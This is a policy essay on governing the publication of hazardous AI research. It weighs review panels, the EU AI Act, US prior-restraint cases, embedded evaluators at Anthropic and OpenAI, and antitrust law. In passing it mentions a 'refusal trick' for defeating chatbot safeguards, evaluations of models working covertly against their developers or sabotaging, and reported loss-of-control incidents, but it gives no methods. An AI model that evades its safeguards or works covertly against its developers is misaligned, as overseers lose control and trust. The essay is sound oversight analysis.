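Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a 12-member ethics board whose advice it was free to reject. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow trial of drones armed with Tasers, according to AI News. A few weeks later Axon announced a much larger plan to place such drones in schools and other possible targets of mass shootings. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said he had begged Axon's chief executive to consult the board first.

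MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned at about the same time as the company halted its Taser drone plan. Public embarrassment may have stopped Axon after the board's vote had failed to. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine said they had influenced some of Axon's earlier decisions. But a board can use mass resignation only once, and The Markup reports that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

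Companies can also withdraw public promises. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. In 1939, Joliot's team similarly worried that they would hold back while others went ahead. A shared panel could ease that worry among its members, because they would all wait under the same rules, but it couldn't ease their worry about a competitor that never joined.

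A panel also can't advise on papers it never receives. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company was especially reluctant to release work that competitors could use. A lab with such a policy may keep its most important methods secret for commercial reasons and submit nothing about them.

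Leaving a method unpublished avoids the hazard of publication, but someone could still steal it from the lab. The panel also couldn't check whether the method becomes dangerous in combination with another lab's paper, and safety teams elsewhere wouldn't hear about the weaknesses it revealed.

Commercial secrecy can also make a panel look more effective than it is. Suppose the panel recommends restricting 12 papers in a year and the labs comply with ten of these recommendations, or 83 percent. If the labs already wanted to keep eight of the 12 papers secret, the advice went against their wishes in only four cases, and they followed it in two. The panel could measure its influence by asking authors to record, before the review, whether and when they plan to publish.

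### What advice can do on its own

Advice can still change a lab's decision by making refusal more expensive or waiting cheaper. In the refusal example, the lab loses $1.2 million if it waits alone and $0.4 million if the others wait too. If the lab would lose more in customers, recruits or goodwill by defying the panel than it would by waiting, even a selfish manager would do better to follow the advice.

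A lab has more to lose by ignoring the panel if the panel publishes its reasons. The lab can easily dismiss an unexplained recommendation as excessive caution, but journalists, investors and its own staff can hold it to one that is carefully explained. Liang and colleagues would make any departure from a board's advice public, which serves the same purpose. A hazard panel would have to wait until the paper was out before publishing its reasons, and leave out any details the lab had withheld.

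Advice also helps people inside the lab who already want to delay. A safety researcher who fears retaliation for objecting can cite the advice of three outside reviewers. Authors care more about credit. Szilard suggested in 1939 or 1940 that young physicists who gave up publication should receive extra pay, because they hadn't yet made a name for themselves. A hazard panel could offer dated proof of priority at almost no cost, and member labs could count withheld papers when they decide on promotions.

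Obeying the panel could also help protect a lab in court. If somebody misused a published method and a victim sued, the lab could cite the panel's clearance as evidence that it had taken care. If the lab had ignored a written warning from the panel, the victim's lawyers could use that warning against it. It isn't clear how much weight a court would give to either, but company lawyers would probably take the possibility seriously.

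The same lawyers might then advise the lab not to submit a borderline paper, since it can't ignore a warning it never received. A short list of subjects on which members must submit their papers, like the narrow wartime code, would make this harder. The panel could compare each lab's published papers with its submissions and ask about any that were missing. It still couldn't find a paper that the lab had neither submitted nor published.

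## Who could give the panel power over firms?

The panel can't make a lab submit its papers, but others with power over the lab might be able to. A legislature could require submission. Funders, government buyers, journals, insurers and the other member labs could make it a condition of something the lab wants. Legislation would reach the most labs because it also applies to those that would never join voluntarily. However, the AI laws passed so far mostly cover models, incidents and audits.

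### What AI laws already require

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and ask for access to the source code. It can tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

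None of this lets the Commission stop a paper. The Act excludes research and development on a model before the model reaches the market, and its duties apply to models rather than papers. If the Commission investigated a chatbot already on sale, it might obtain the training settings in the refusal paper, but it couldn't order the authors to keep them secret.

The Act does offer useful rules on conflicts and confidentiality. It sets up a scientific panel to advise the Commission. The panel's members must be independent of every AI provider and publish a declaration of their interests. The independence rule would exclude all 28 lab reviewers in the running example. The Act also requires officials and experts who handle companies' documents to protect trade secrets and source code.

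American states have passed narrower laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. California has had a similar law, SB 53, since January 2026. It lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. A hazard panel could ask the same of a lab that submits a redacted manuscript.

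Illinois's SB 315 covers safety audits. Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who check AI companies, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the state's new laws create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation could help a panel's chair find reviewers, but auditing a company's safeguards doesn't normally involve judging its next paper. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation.

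A legislature could extend any of these laws to manuscripts on listed subjects. The extended law would not cover labs that do no business in that jurisdiction, and it would probably make the panel less independent. Officials who appoint or fund reviewers can pressure them, and a government that receives every dangerous paper may want to use some of the research.

### Prior restraint in the United States

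An American law that made labs wait for the panel's permission to publish would face a constitutional problem. It would be a *prior restraint*, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards, and US courts rarely allow this. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers, but said the government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

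The government briefly won a case about technical information in March 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. But the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if it never came from a government file. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner.

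In September a newspaper in the same state printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on the order, so it is weak authority for a similar one about AI. The case also involved a statute on a narrow subject and a weapon that could destroy cities, and a lawyer who wanted to stop the refusal paper would have no such statute or weapon to point to.

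Daniel Bernstein's case is closer to AI research, because it concerned software. As a graduate student at Berkeley he wrote an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, because export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon. He sued in 1995. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by 2 to 1, holding that source code can be protected speech. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and could refuse a licence without review by a court.

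The appeals court then withdrew that decision by agreeing to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. So Bernstein's victory isn't a binding precedent either. Still, the judges' objections are a good guide to what a compulsory panel would need. The law would have to name the subjects it covers and give reviewers a short deadline, such as the two weeks that Wasil and colleagues suggest. If the panel wanted a longer delay, it would have to go promptly to a judge and prove its case, and even with these limits the law might fail.

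A law that required labs to send the panel a paper two weeks before publication, but left them free to publish afterwards, would probably be easier to defend. The panel would have time to object, but its advice would not be binding. Lawyers could still challenge the two-week wait as a short prior restraint.

### Secrecy orders, export rules and grants

The US government has a few narrower powers over research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks disclosing it would harm national security. The office reviews each order every year, and the inventor can claim compensation. But the law works through patent applications, so a lab that wants to publish a training method without applying for a patent wouldn't normally come to the office's attention.

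Export controls cover some unpublished technical information, but they exempt published material and most basic research that is intended for publication. The research exemption applies only if the researchers are free to publish, so a lab that agrees to obey the panel might lose it until the panel clears the paper. If the paper contained controlled technology, the lab could then need a licence to show it to a foreign reviewer, because US rules can treat that as an export even when the reviewer is in California. A panel that only gives advice would be less likely to cause this problem.

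The Netherlands has applied export law to a manuscript. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his bird flu paper to *Science*. He received one in April 2012 but contested the requirement. In 2013 a Dutch court upheld it, ruling that the exemption for basic research didn't apply because his experiments had a practical aim. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence, since he already had one.

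The Dutch approach requires an author to get an official's permission before sending a paper to a journal, which American courts would probably view with more suspicion. It also has the same gap for AI. The licence requirement applied because the virus was on a control list, and a list of pathogens, machines and materials doesn't cover a new way to fine-tune a chatbot. Officials can't add a method to the list until someone tells them about it.

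Research funders can make review a condition of a grant, so that a researcher who ignores it loses the money. This would mainly give the panel power over universities. The panel has more need of power over the big labs, but they mostly pay for their own research. Government funders also face legal limits. In *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal court struck down a contract clause that required Stanford to get a federal health agency's approval before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart device. A private foundation has more freedom, because the constitutional guarantee of free speech only restrains the government.

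### Customers, conferences, insurers and contracts

Government buyers have more influence over the big labs. In the refusal example, a lab that waits alone for six months ends up $1.2 million worse off. Suppose its government contracts bring in $20 million of profit a year, and ignoring the panel creates a 10 percent chance of losing one year's profit. Ignoring the panel would then cost the lab $2 million on average, so even a selfish manager would wait. A purchasing rule would not affect labs that don't sell to that government, including most foreign ones. It would also give a government department a way to suppress papers that embarrass it, much as the NSA allegedly used its position as a customer to put pressure on Xerox.

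Conferences and journals could reject any paper on a listed subject that lacks a certificate from the panel. This would matter to academics and to young researchers who need publications, but not much to a lab that can post the refusal paper on its own website. Rejection would also come too late if the authors had already posted a preprint, though a conference could require the certificate to be older than the preprint. Enforcement by conferences would probably harm the panel's independence less than any other arrangement, because a conference doesn't compete with the authors and gains little from any single verdict.

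An insurer could refuse to pay for harm from a paper that a lab published against the panel's advice. If the lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a $10 million claim, losing the cover costs it $2 million on average, again enough to make waiting worthwhile. The richest labs could do without the insurance. Insurers would also want the panel to be too cautious, since they pay for the harm a paper causes but earn nothing from its benefits.

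Member labs could give the panel power by signing a contract with penalties. Such a contract avoids the problem of prior restraint, as long as the government doesn't force anyone to sign. Even the government can sometimes enforce such a promise. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement requiring a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review, and he lost the profits from his book.

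A penalty above $1.2 million should be enough to stop a lab from publishing early, because the other members will certainly notice. Failing to submit a paper is much harder to punish. If skipping review saves a lab $400,000 and the panel catches only one omission in ten, the penalty has to exceed $4 million to deter it. American courts may refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the other parties' likely loss. Most of the damage from a dangerous paper falls on the public, who haven't signed the contract, so a judge might not count it as part of that loss.

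The panel could instead expel a lab, which would then lose the early warnings that other members receive. But expulsion would also free the lab from all the panel's restrictions. Any fines should go to an outside charity, because otherwise the other labs would profit when the panel ruled against a competitor. The contract would also have to satisfy competition law, since the labs would be rivals agreeing to hold back work.

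### The White House accord

Many of the largest labs have already made a weaker joint promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor. Crowell & Moring note that the accord is voluntary and says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

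The accord doesn't mention a panel for manuscripts, and it lets each company choose its own auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing. Companies that haven't signed can ignore it, and signatories face no legal penalty for ignoring it. The accord's main use for a hazard panel is political, because a company that has publicly accepted outside auditors will find it harder to argue that outsiders can never see its secrets.

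### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more demanding promise earlier that month. Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

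On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms. This table compares four of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; six METR staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
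| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers; six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, test results and documents; researchers approved by OpenAI | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

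METR's work at OpenAI will at first cover only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI admits that this is less than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on another assessment, but haven't settled its scope.

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that nobody can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's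 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the outside teams too. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support this objection.

Apollo's rules on employee interviews would also suit a hazard panel, with some changes. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the project. A panel could record that a lab refused to answer a question without revealing what the question was about.

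An evaluator with full access might solve part of the panel's staffing problem. METR's people at Anthropic can learn what the lab already knows, including some unpublished methods, so they could judge whether a competitor's refusal paper is new. But they would then know Anthropic's secrets while reviewing its rival's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods, and a panel that recruited embedded evaluators would need both.

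Commercial ties are already a problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. At OpenAI, the main audience for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. An evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to soften its criticism of the firm.

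In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) listed evaluators' limited independence among the problems that an international body of developers and evaluators might solve. Such a body could choose the evaluators, as a panel's chair would, but that would help only if the developers didn't control the body.

Reviewers have still criticized a firm that gave them access voluntarily. In March, before the embedding began, METR (2026) read the full version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and assessed whether the public version's redactions were justified. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in another Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought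 gave little evidence about the overall risk.

The terms that the two companies have announced do not let an evaluator stop a training run or delay a publication. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's four projects also do not include a check on whether the company follows its own safety rules. Embedded evaluators can tell the public that something is wrong, so they are in about the same position as an advisory panel, but with much better access.

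### Would compulsion make labs less candid?

A binding rule could bring in labs that would otherwise stay away, but their lawyers would influence what the panel receives. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US government office to collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities through both compulsory and voluntary channels. It warns that if definitions are vague, companies may report too much to avoid being punished for an omission, or too little if they fear that the law won't protect what they say.

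Overreporting would overwhelm a small panel. If the seven labs sent in 600 papers a year instead of 60, full reviews would take about ten full-time posts instead of one. Triage would reduce the workload, but reviewers who skim hundreds of harmless papers are more likely to miss a hazardous one.

Underreporting is harder to detect. A lab could classify the refusal work as product maintenance, or discuss its risks in a meeting and write nothing down. The risk statement is especially prone to underreporting, because a victim's lawyer could later use an author's description of the worst possible misuse. Labs' lawyers have recent reason to worry, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state says showed a "loss of control".

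Suppose ten labs each write two dangerous papers a year. Seven labs belong to a voluntary panel and submit 90 percent of theirs, so the panel receives 12.6 of the 20 papers on average. Three honest reviewers decide by majority, and each recognises a danger 80 percent of the time, so the panel catches about 11.3 dangerous papers. Suppose instead that a law covers all ten labs, but they write such guarded risk statements that each reviewer recognises a danger only 70 percent of the time. The panel then catches 78 percent of the dangerous papers it receives. It catches more under the law than as a voluntary panel only if the labs submit more than 72 percent of their dangerous papers.

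The labs might well submit that many if they could safely be honest. American aviation combines the two approaches. Airlines must report accidents, while NASA runs a separate scheme for confidential, voluntary reports of near misses. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. A law on hazard review could similarly require labs to submit papers on a short list of subjects, and stop prosecutors and private plaintiffs from using the risk statement against them. Prosecutors and plaintiffs should still be able to use the underlying facts, or a lab could escape responsibility for a known danger by disclosing it in the statement.

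Employees also need protection. Thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, other researchers may now hesitate to answer an outsider's questions. Giving employees a legal right to speak to the panel would probably do more to improve the panel's information than a larger fine for the company.

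Moving work abroad remains the hardest of these tactics to prevent. The EU applies its model rules to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based, so a lab gains little by moving its engineers abroad. A regulator has no similar leverage over a manuscript, because a lab's office in another country can post it for anyone to read for free.

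## Does competition law allow rivals to review each other's work?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, probably allows an advisory panel that sticks to technical risks in both the United States and Europe, but no court or regulator seems to have considered one. The law limits what rivals may tell each other and what they may agree to do, and a hazard panel involves both. In the running example, one lab shows its unpublished training settings to a competitor's engineer, and seven competitors hold back work on the advice of a body they fund together. A government could therefore punish labs for organising hazard review themselves, even if it never requires such review.

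### Sharing secrets and agreeing to wait

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the two ways courts decide which restraints are unreasonable. They treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves (*per se*), without asking whether they did any harm. These include deals to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits for competition against the damage.

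Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and looser coordination called "concerted practices". The regulator has to prove that an agreement affects competition unless the agreement's object is to restrict it. Either way, the companies can defend the agreement by showing that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that enough competition remains. Article 101 specifically mentions limits on technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

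American courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, so it matters what rivals share. The training settings in the refusal paper reveal little about prices or customers. But a manuscript can also show how much computing power a competitor has and when it plans to launch something, and a lab that knows this could compete less hard. European officials can act against such an exchange even without an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official made this point about pricing software.

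Agreeing to delay is riskier. Holland & Knight discusses proposals for labs to slow AI development together and warns that a court could treat this as a limit on output. A safety motive might not protect the labs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

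Delaying a paper affects customers less than delaying a product, though, because labs sell access to models and give their papers away. A six-month wait for the refusal paper would hardly change what customers can buy. The wait would look much worse if the panel also told the authors not to use the method in their own products. It would also look bad if it hid a fault from customers. The refusal trick works on several companies' chatbots, and a business choosing between them would like to know that. Publishing a redacted version that reports the weakness but leaves out the settings is therefore legally safer than publishing nothing.

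### Hydrolevel and the boiler letter

The most important case for a hazard panel is the Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (Blackmun, 1982). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was a non-profit with over 90,000 members. Volunteers, many from industry, did much of the work on its safety codes. The codes were advisory, but 46 states had adopted the one for boilers, so a manufacturer whose product didn't meet it had a serious problem.

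The code required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because they might otherwise explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newer competitor, sold one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, an important customer, from M&M.

John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter so that it would get a negative answer, and another M&M vice president signed it.

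An ASME employee followed the usual routine and passed the letter to Hardin, who was allowed to answer without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as unofficial. Hardin, who had helped to write the question, replied that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on ASME's stationery. An appeals court later pointed out that Hardin's reasoning was flawed, because a cutoff placed high enough would stop the fuel in time even with a delay.

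M&M had its salesmen tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer, and in March 1972 it demanded a correction. James had become chairman of the subcommittee by the time it considered the complaint. He reported the subcommittee's recommendation to the main committee and suggested a warning paragraph for the reply. ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of the first letter, and customers stayed wary of the device.

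The *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974. ASME then investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the original letter, and his role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued a few months later. Before the trial, it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

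The other defendants settled, and a jury found against ASME. ASME argued that it shouldn't be liable unless it had approved the scheme or its officials had meant to benefit ASME. The Supreme Court disagreed by 6 to 3. Hardin had *apparent authority*, meaning that outsiders reasonably took him to be speaking for ASME, and his letter did damage because of ASME's reputation. Blackmun added that making ASME liable only for schemes it had approved would give it a reason not to look for others. The Court also held that ASME's non-profit status was no defence.

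Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had exposed it to potentially crippling damages, because a company that wins a private antitrust case receives three times its loss.

### How a panel could avoid ASME's mistakes

ASME was held liable even though its codes and Hardin's letter were only advisory, so a hazard panel can't rely on its advisory status for protection. If a rival reviewer abuses the panel's name to hurt a competitor, the panel may have to pay even though it knew nothing and gained nothing. Suppose a court finds that a lab lost $3 million this way. The panel would owe three times that, $9 million, which is 25 years of its $360,000 reviewing budget. It would need insurance, or a promise from the member labs to cover such claims.

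The panel can avoid most of what went wrong at ASME with simple rules. Nobody should answer a question they helped to write, and the panel should record who suggested each inquiry. The panel should not send unofficial replies on its letterhead, because customers treated Hardin's as official. The person who signs a verdict should read the reasoning, not just the conclusion. James helped answer a complaint that named him, and the panel should forbid this.

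ASCE (2011), the American civil engineers' society, draws a milder lesson for its members. It considers committee work by people from industry ethical and valuable if the committee is balanced and everyone fully discloses their interests and acts in good faith. That is a fair standard for engineers, but good faith is hard to check, and ASME's own investigators failed to check it.

The Supreme Court also noted that nobody in the case was challenging a good-faith reading of the code "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations". It didn't promise that such a reading would always be lawful, but the remark gives a panel a reason to keep evidence of its reasoning. A completed form on who could misuse a paper, and on what scale, would help show that the verdict was based on safety. The panel would have to keep the form long enough to use it in court, which conflicts with deleting forms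 so that they can't be stolen.

### The missing American guidance

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew their 24-year-old guidelines for American companies on working with competitors. The FTC said they no longer gave reliable guidance and told businesses to review the statutes and court decisions instead. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). As of December 2026 they do not appear to have issued any.

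The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is the nearest substitute. Companies had been reluctant to warn each other about attacks because their lawyers feared antitrust claims, and the agencies replied that antitrust law shouldn't be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical details, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, not prices, output or strategic plans. The refusal paper's account of how the trick works resembles those technical details, but a recommendation to wait six months doesn't, and Mondaq thinks the statement doesn't settle questions about the timing of releases.

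Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which sharing certain information for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Congress extended the law in February 2026 only until the end of September, so the protection has lapsed unless Congress has renewed it since. A draft AI bill in the House would extend it through fiscal year 2035, but Roll Call reported that political objections have held up a long-term renewal. Even if the law is in force, it probably doesn't cover a paper about training a chatbot to help with weapons, because it was designed for ordinary cybersecurity.

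### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission still has guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which it revised in 2023. If a lab receives a competitor's plans, European law presumes that it will use them unless it objects. The guidelines suggest sending sensitive information to an independent trustee or a *clean team*, a small group that stays out of the business decisions the information could affect. A reviewer from a rival lab who doesn't work on similar projects at their own lab is much like a member of a clean team.

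The guidelines also list conditions under which joint technical standards normally raise no concern: anyone may take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the result on fair terms. A hazard panel could admit any developer and make compliance voluntary. It couldn't be fully transparent, because it can't show outsiders a paper it is advising a lab to withhold.

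### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025, all the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. In testimony to Congress, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that SpaceXAI and all the smaller developers are outside the Forum.

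Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives three categories of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The refusal trick belongs in the first category, so members could already warn each other about it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared collections of tricks for defeating safeguards, improved safety procedures, and information about security flaws.

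The agreement's main safeguards are its narrow scope and voluntary sharing. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that the Forum spent a year defining the scope with the firms' experts and lawyers. None of the three categories covers prices, customers or release dates.

The lawyers' caution has limited what the firms discuss. Just Security quotes Meserole's testimony about *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a competitor's model. He said the members had been careful about discussing how to detect it and had not discussed how to counter it. If six firms with a signed agreement hesitate to discuss a common defence, they would probably hesitate much more before agreeing to hold back papers. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called for clearer protections for sharing. The firms would benefit from looser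 rules, so they may overstate how much the law deters them.

### Possible protections

| Protection | Effect on the risk from sharing secrets | Effect on the risk from agreeing to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Independent staff between the labs | Large, if competitors see only what they need | Moderate, because competitors don't decide |
| Advice without joint enforcement | None | Large |
| Written criteria | Moderate, if they exclude commercial plans | Moderate |
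| Appeals | None; they add readers | Small, but they can correct an abuse |
| Clearance from an agency | Large, but only for that agency | Large, but only for that agency |
| Exemption by statute | Large | Depends on the wording |

Passing sensitive information through an intermediary doesn't make the exchange lawful. Mayer Brown reports that in February 2026 Britain's competition authority began investigating whether big hotel chains had shared information through a common data supplier. A hazard panel's staff should therefore remove launch dates and computing budgets before a rival reviewer sees a manuscript. This would weaken the review very little unless those details affect the danger.

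Purely advisory verdicts are the best protection against a charge of agreeing to delay, because each lab makes its own decision. But they also make waiting much harder to accept, because a lab loses far less if it knows that the others will wait too, and it can't know that without some assurance from them. A court could treat that assurance as the illegal agreement, and a contract with penalties would be even stronger evidence. The panel can reduce this problem by advising on one paper at a time and never asking the labs to promise each other anything, but labs would then be less likely to comply.

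Written criteria and appeals help mainly by making an abuse like Hardin's easier to spot. The criteria should be specific enough for an outsider to check a verdict against them, and appeals should go to people with no stake in the product.

A panel could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern, according to Mondaq. Just Security objects that such letters often take months, which is too slow for urgent collaboration. The delay matters less for a standing panel, because it needs one letter about its procedures, not one for each paper. More seriously, a letter doesn't stop state governments or private companies from suing. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor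 Collaborations* reports that 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose exceptions for particular industries and want information sharing watched closely.

### The bill in the Senate

Only Congress could protect a panel from all of these American plaintiffs. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let companies exchange information about listed AI risks, including AI assistance with weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Companies could also agree to delay AI development or releases if they first notified the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction.

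The safeguards are fairly strict. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of any information it received, so a lab whose reviewer passed a competitor's method to the product team could lose its protection. The department could still go to court to stop a delay that was likely to increase overall risk.

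The bill doesn't fit a hazard panel perfectly. Sending the refusal paper to reviewers would probably count as exchanging information. But the clause on delays covers limits on the release, use or development of "artificial intelligence", and a paper that describes a method may not count as that. If it did, and the panel restricted 12 papers a year, the labs would have to send the government 12 notices describing dangerous unpublished work. The bill would keep the notices out of public records, but they would be another collection that someone could steal.

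People at the Law Reform Institute who advised the bill's sponsors make the case for it in Just Security. They argue that even the 2014 statement left enough uncertainty that Congress had to act a year later. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts would prefer guidance, which agencies can amend more easily than Congress can amend a law. One recalls a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and Hydrolevel is a good example. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

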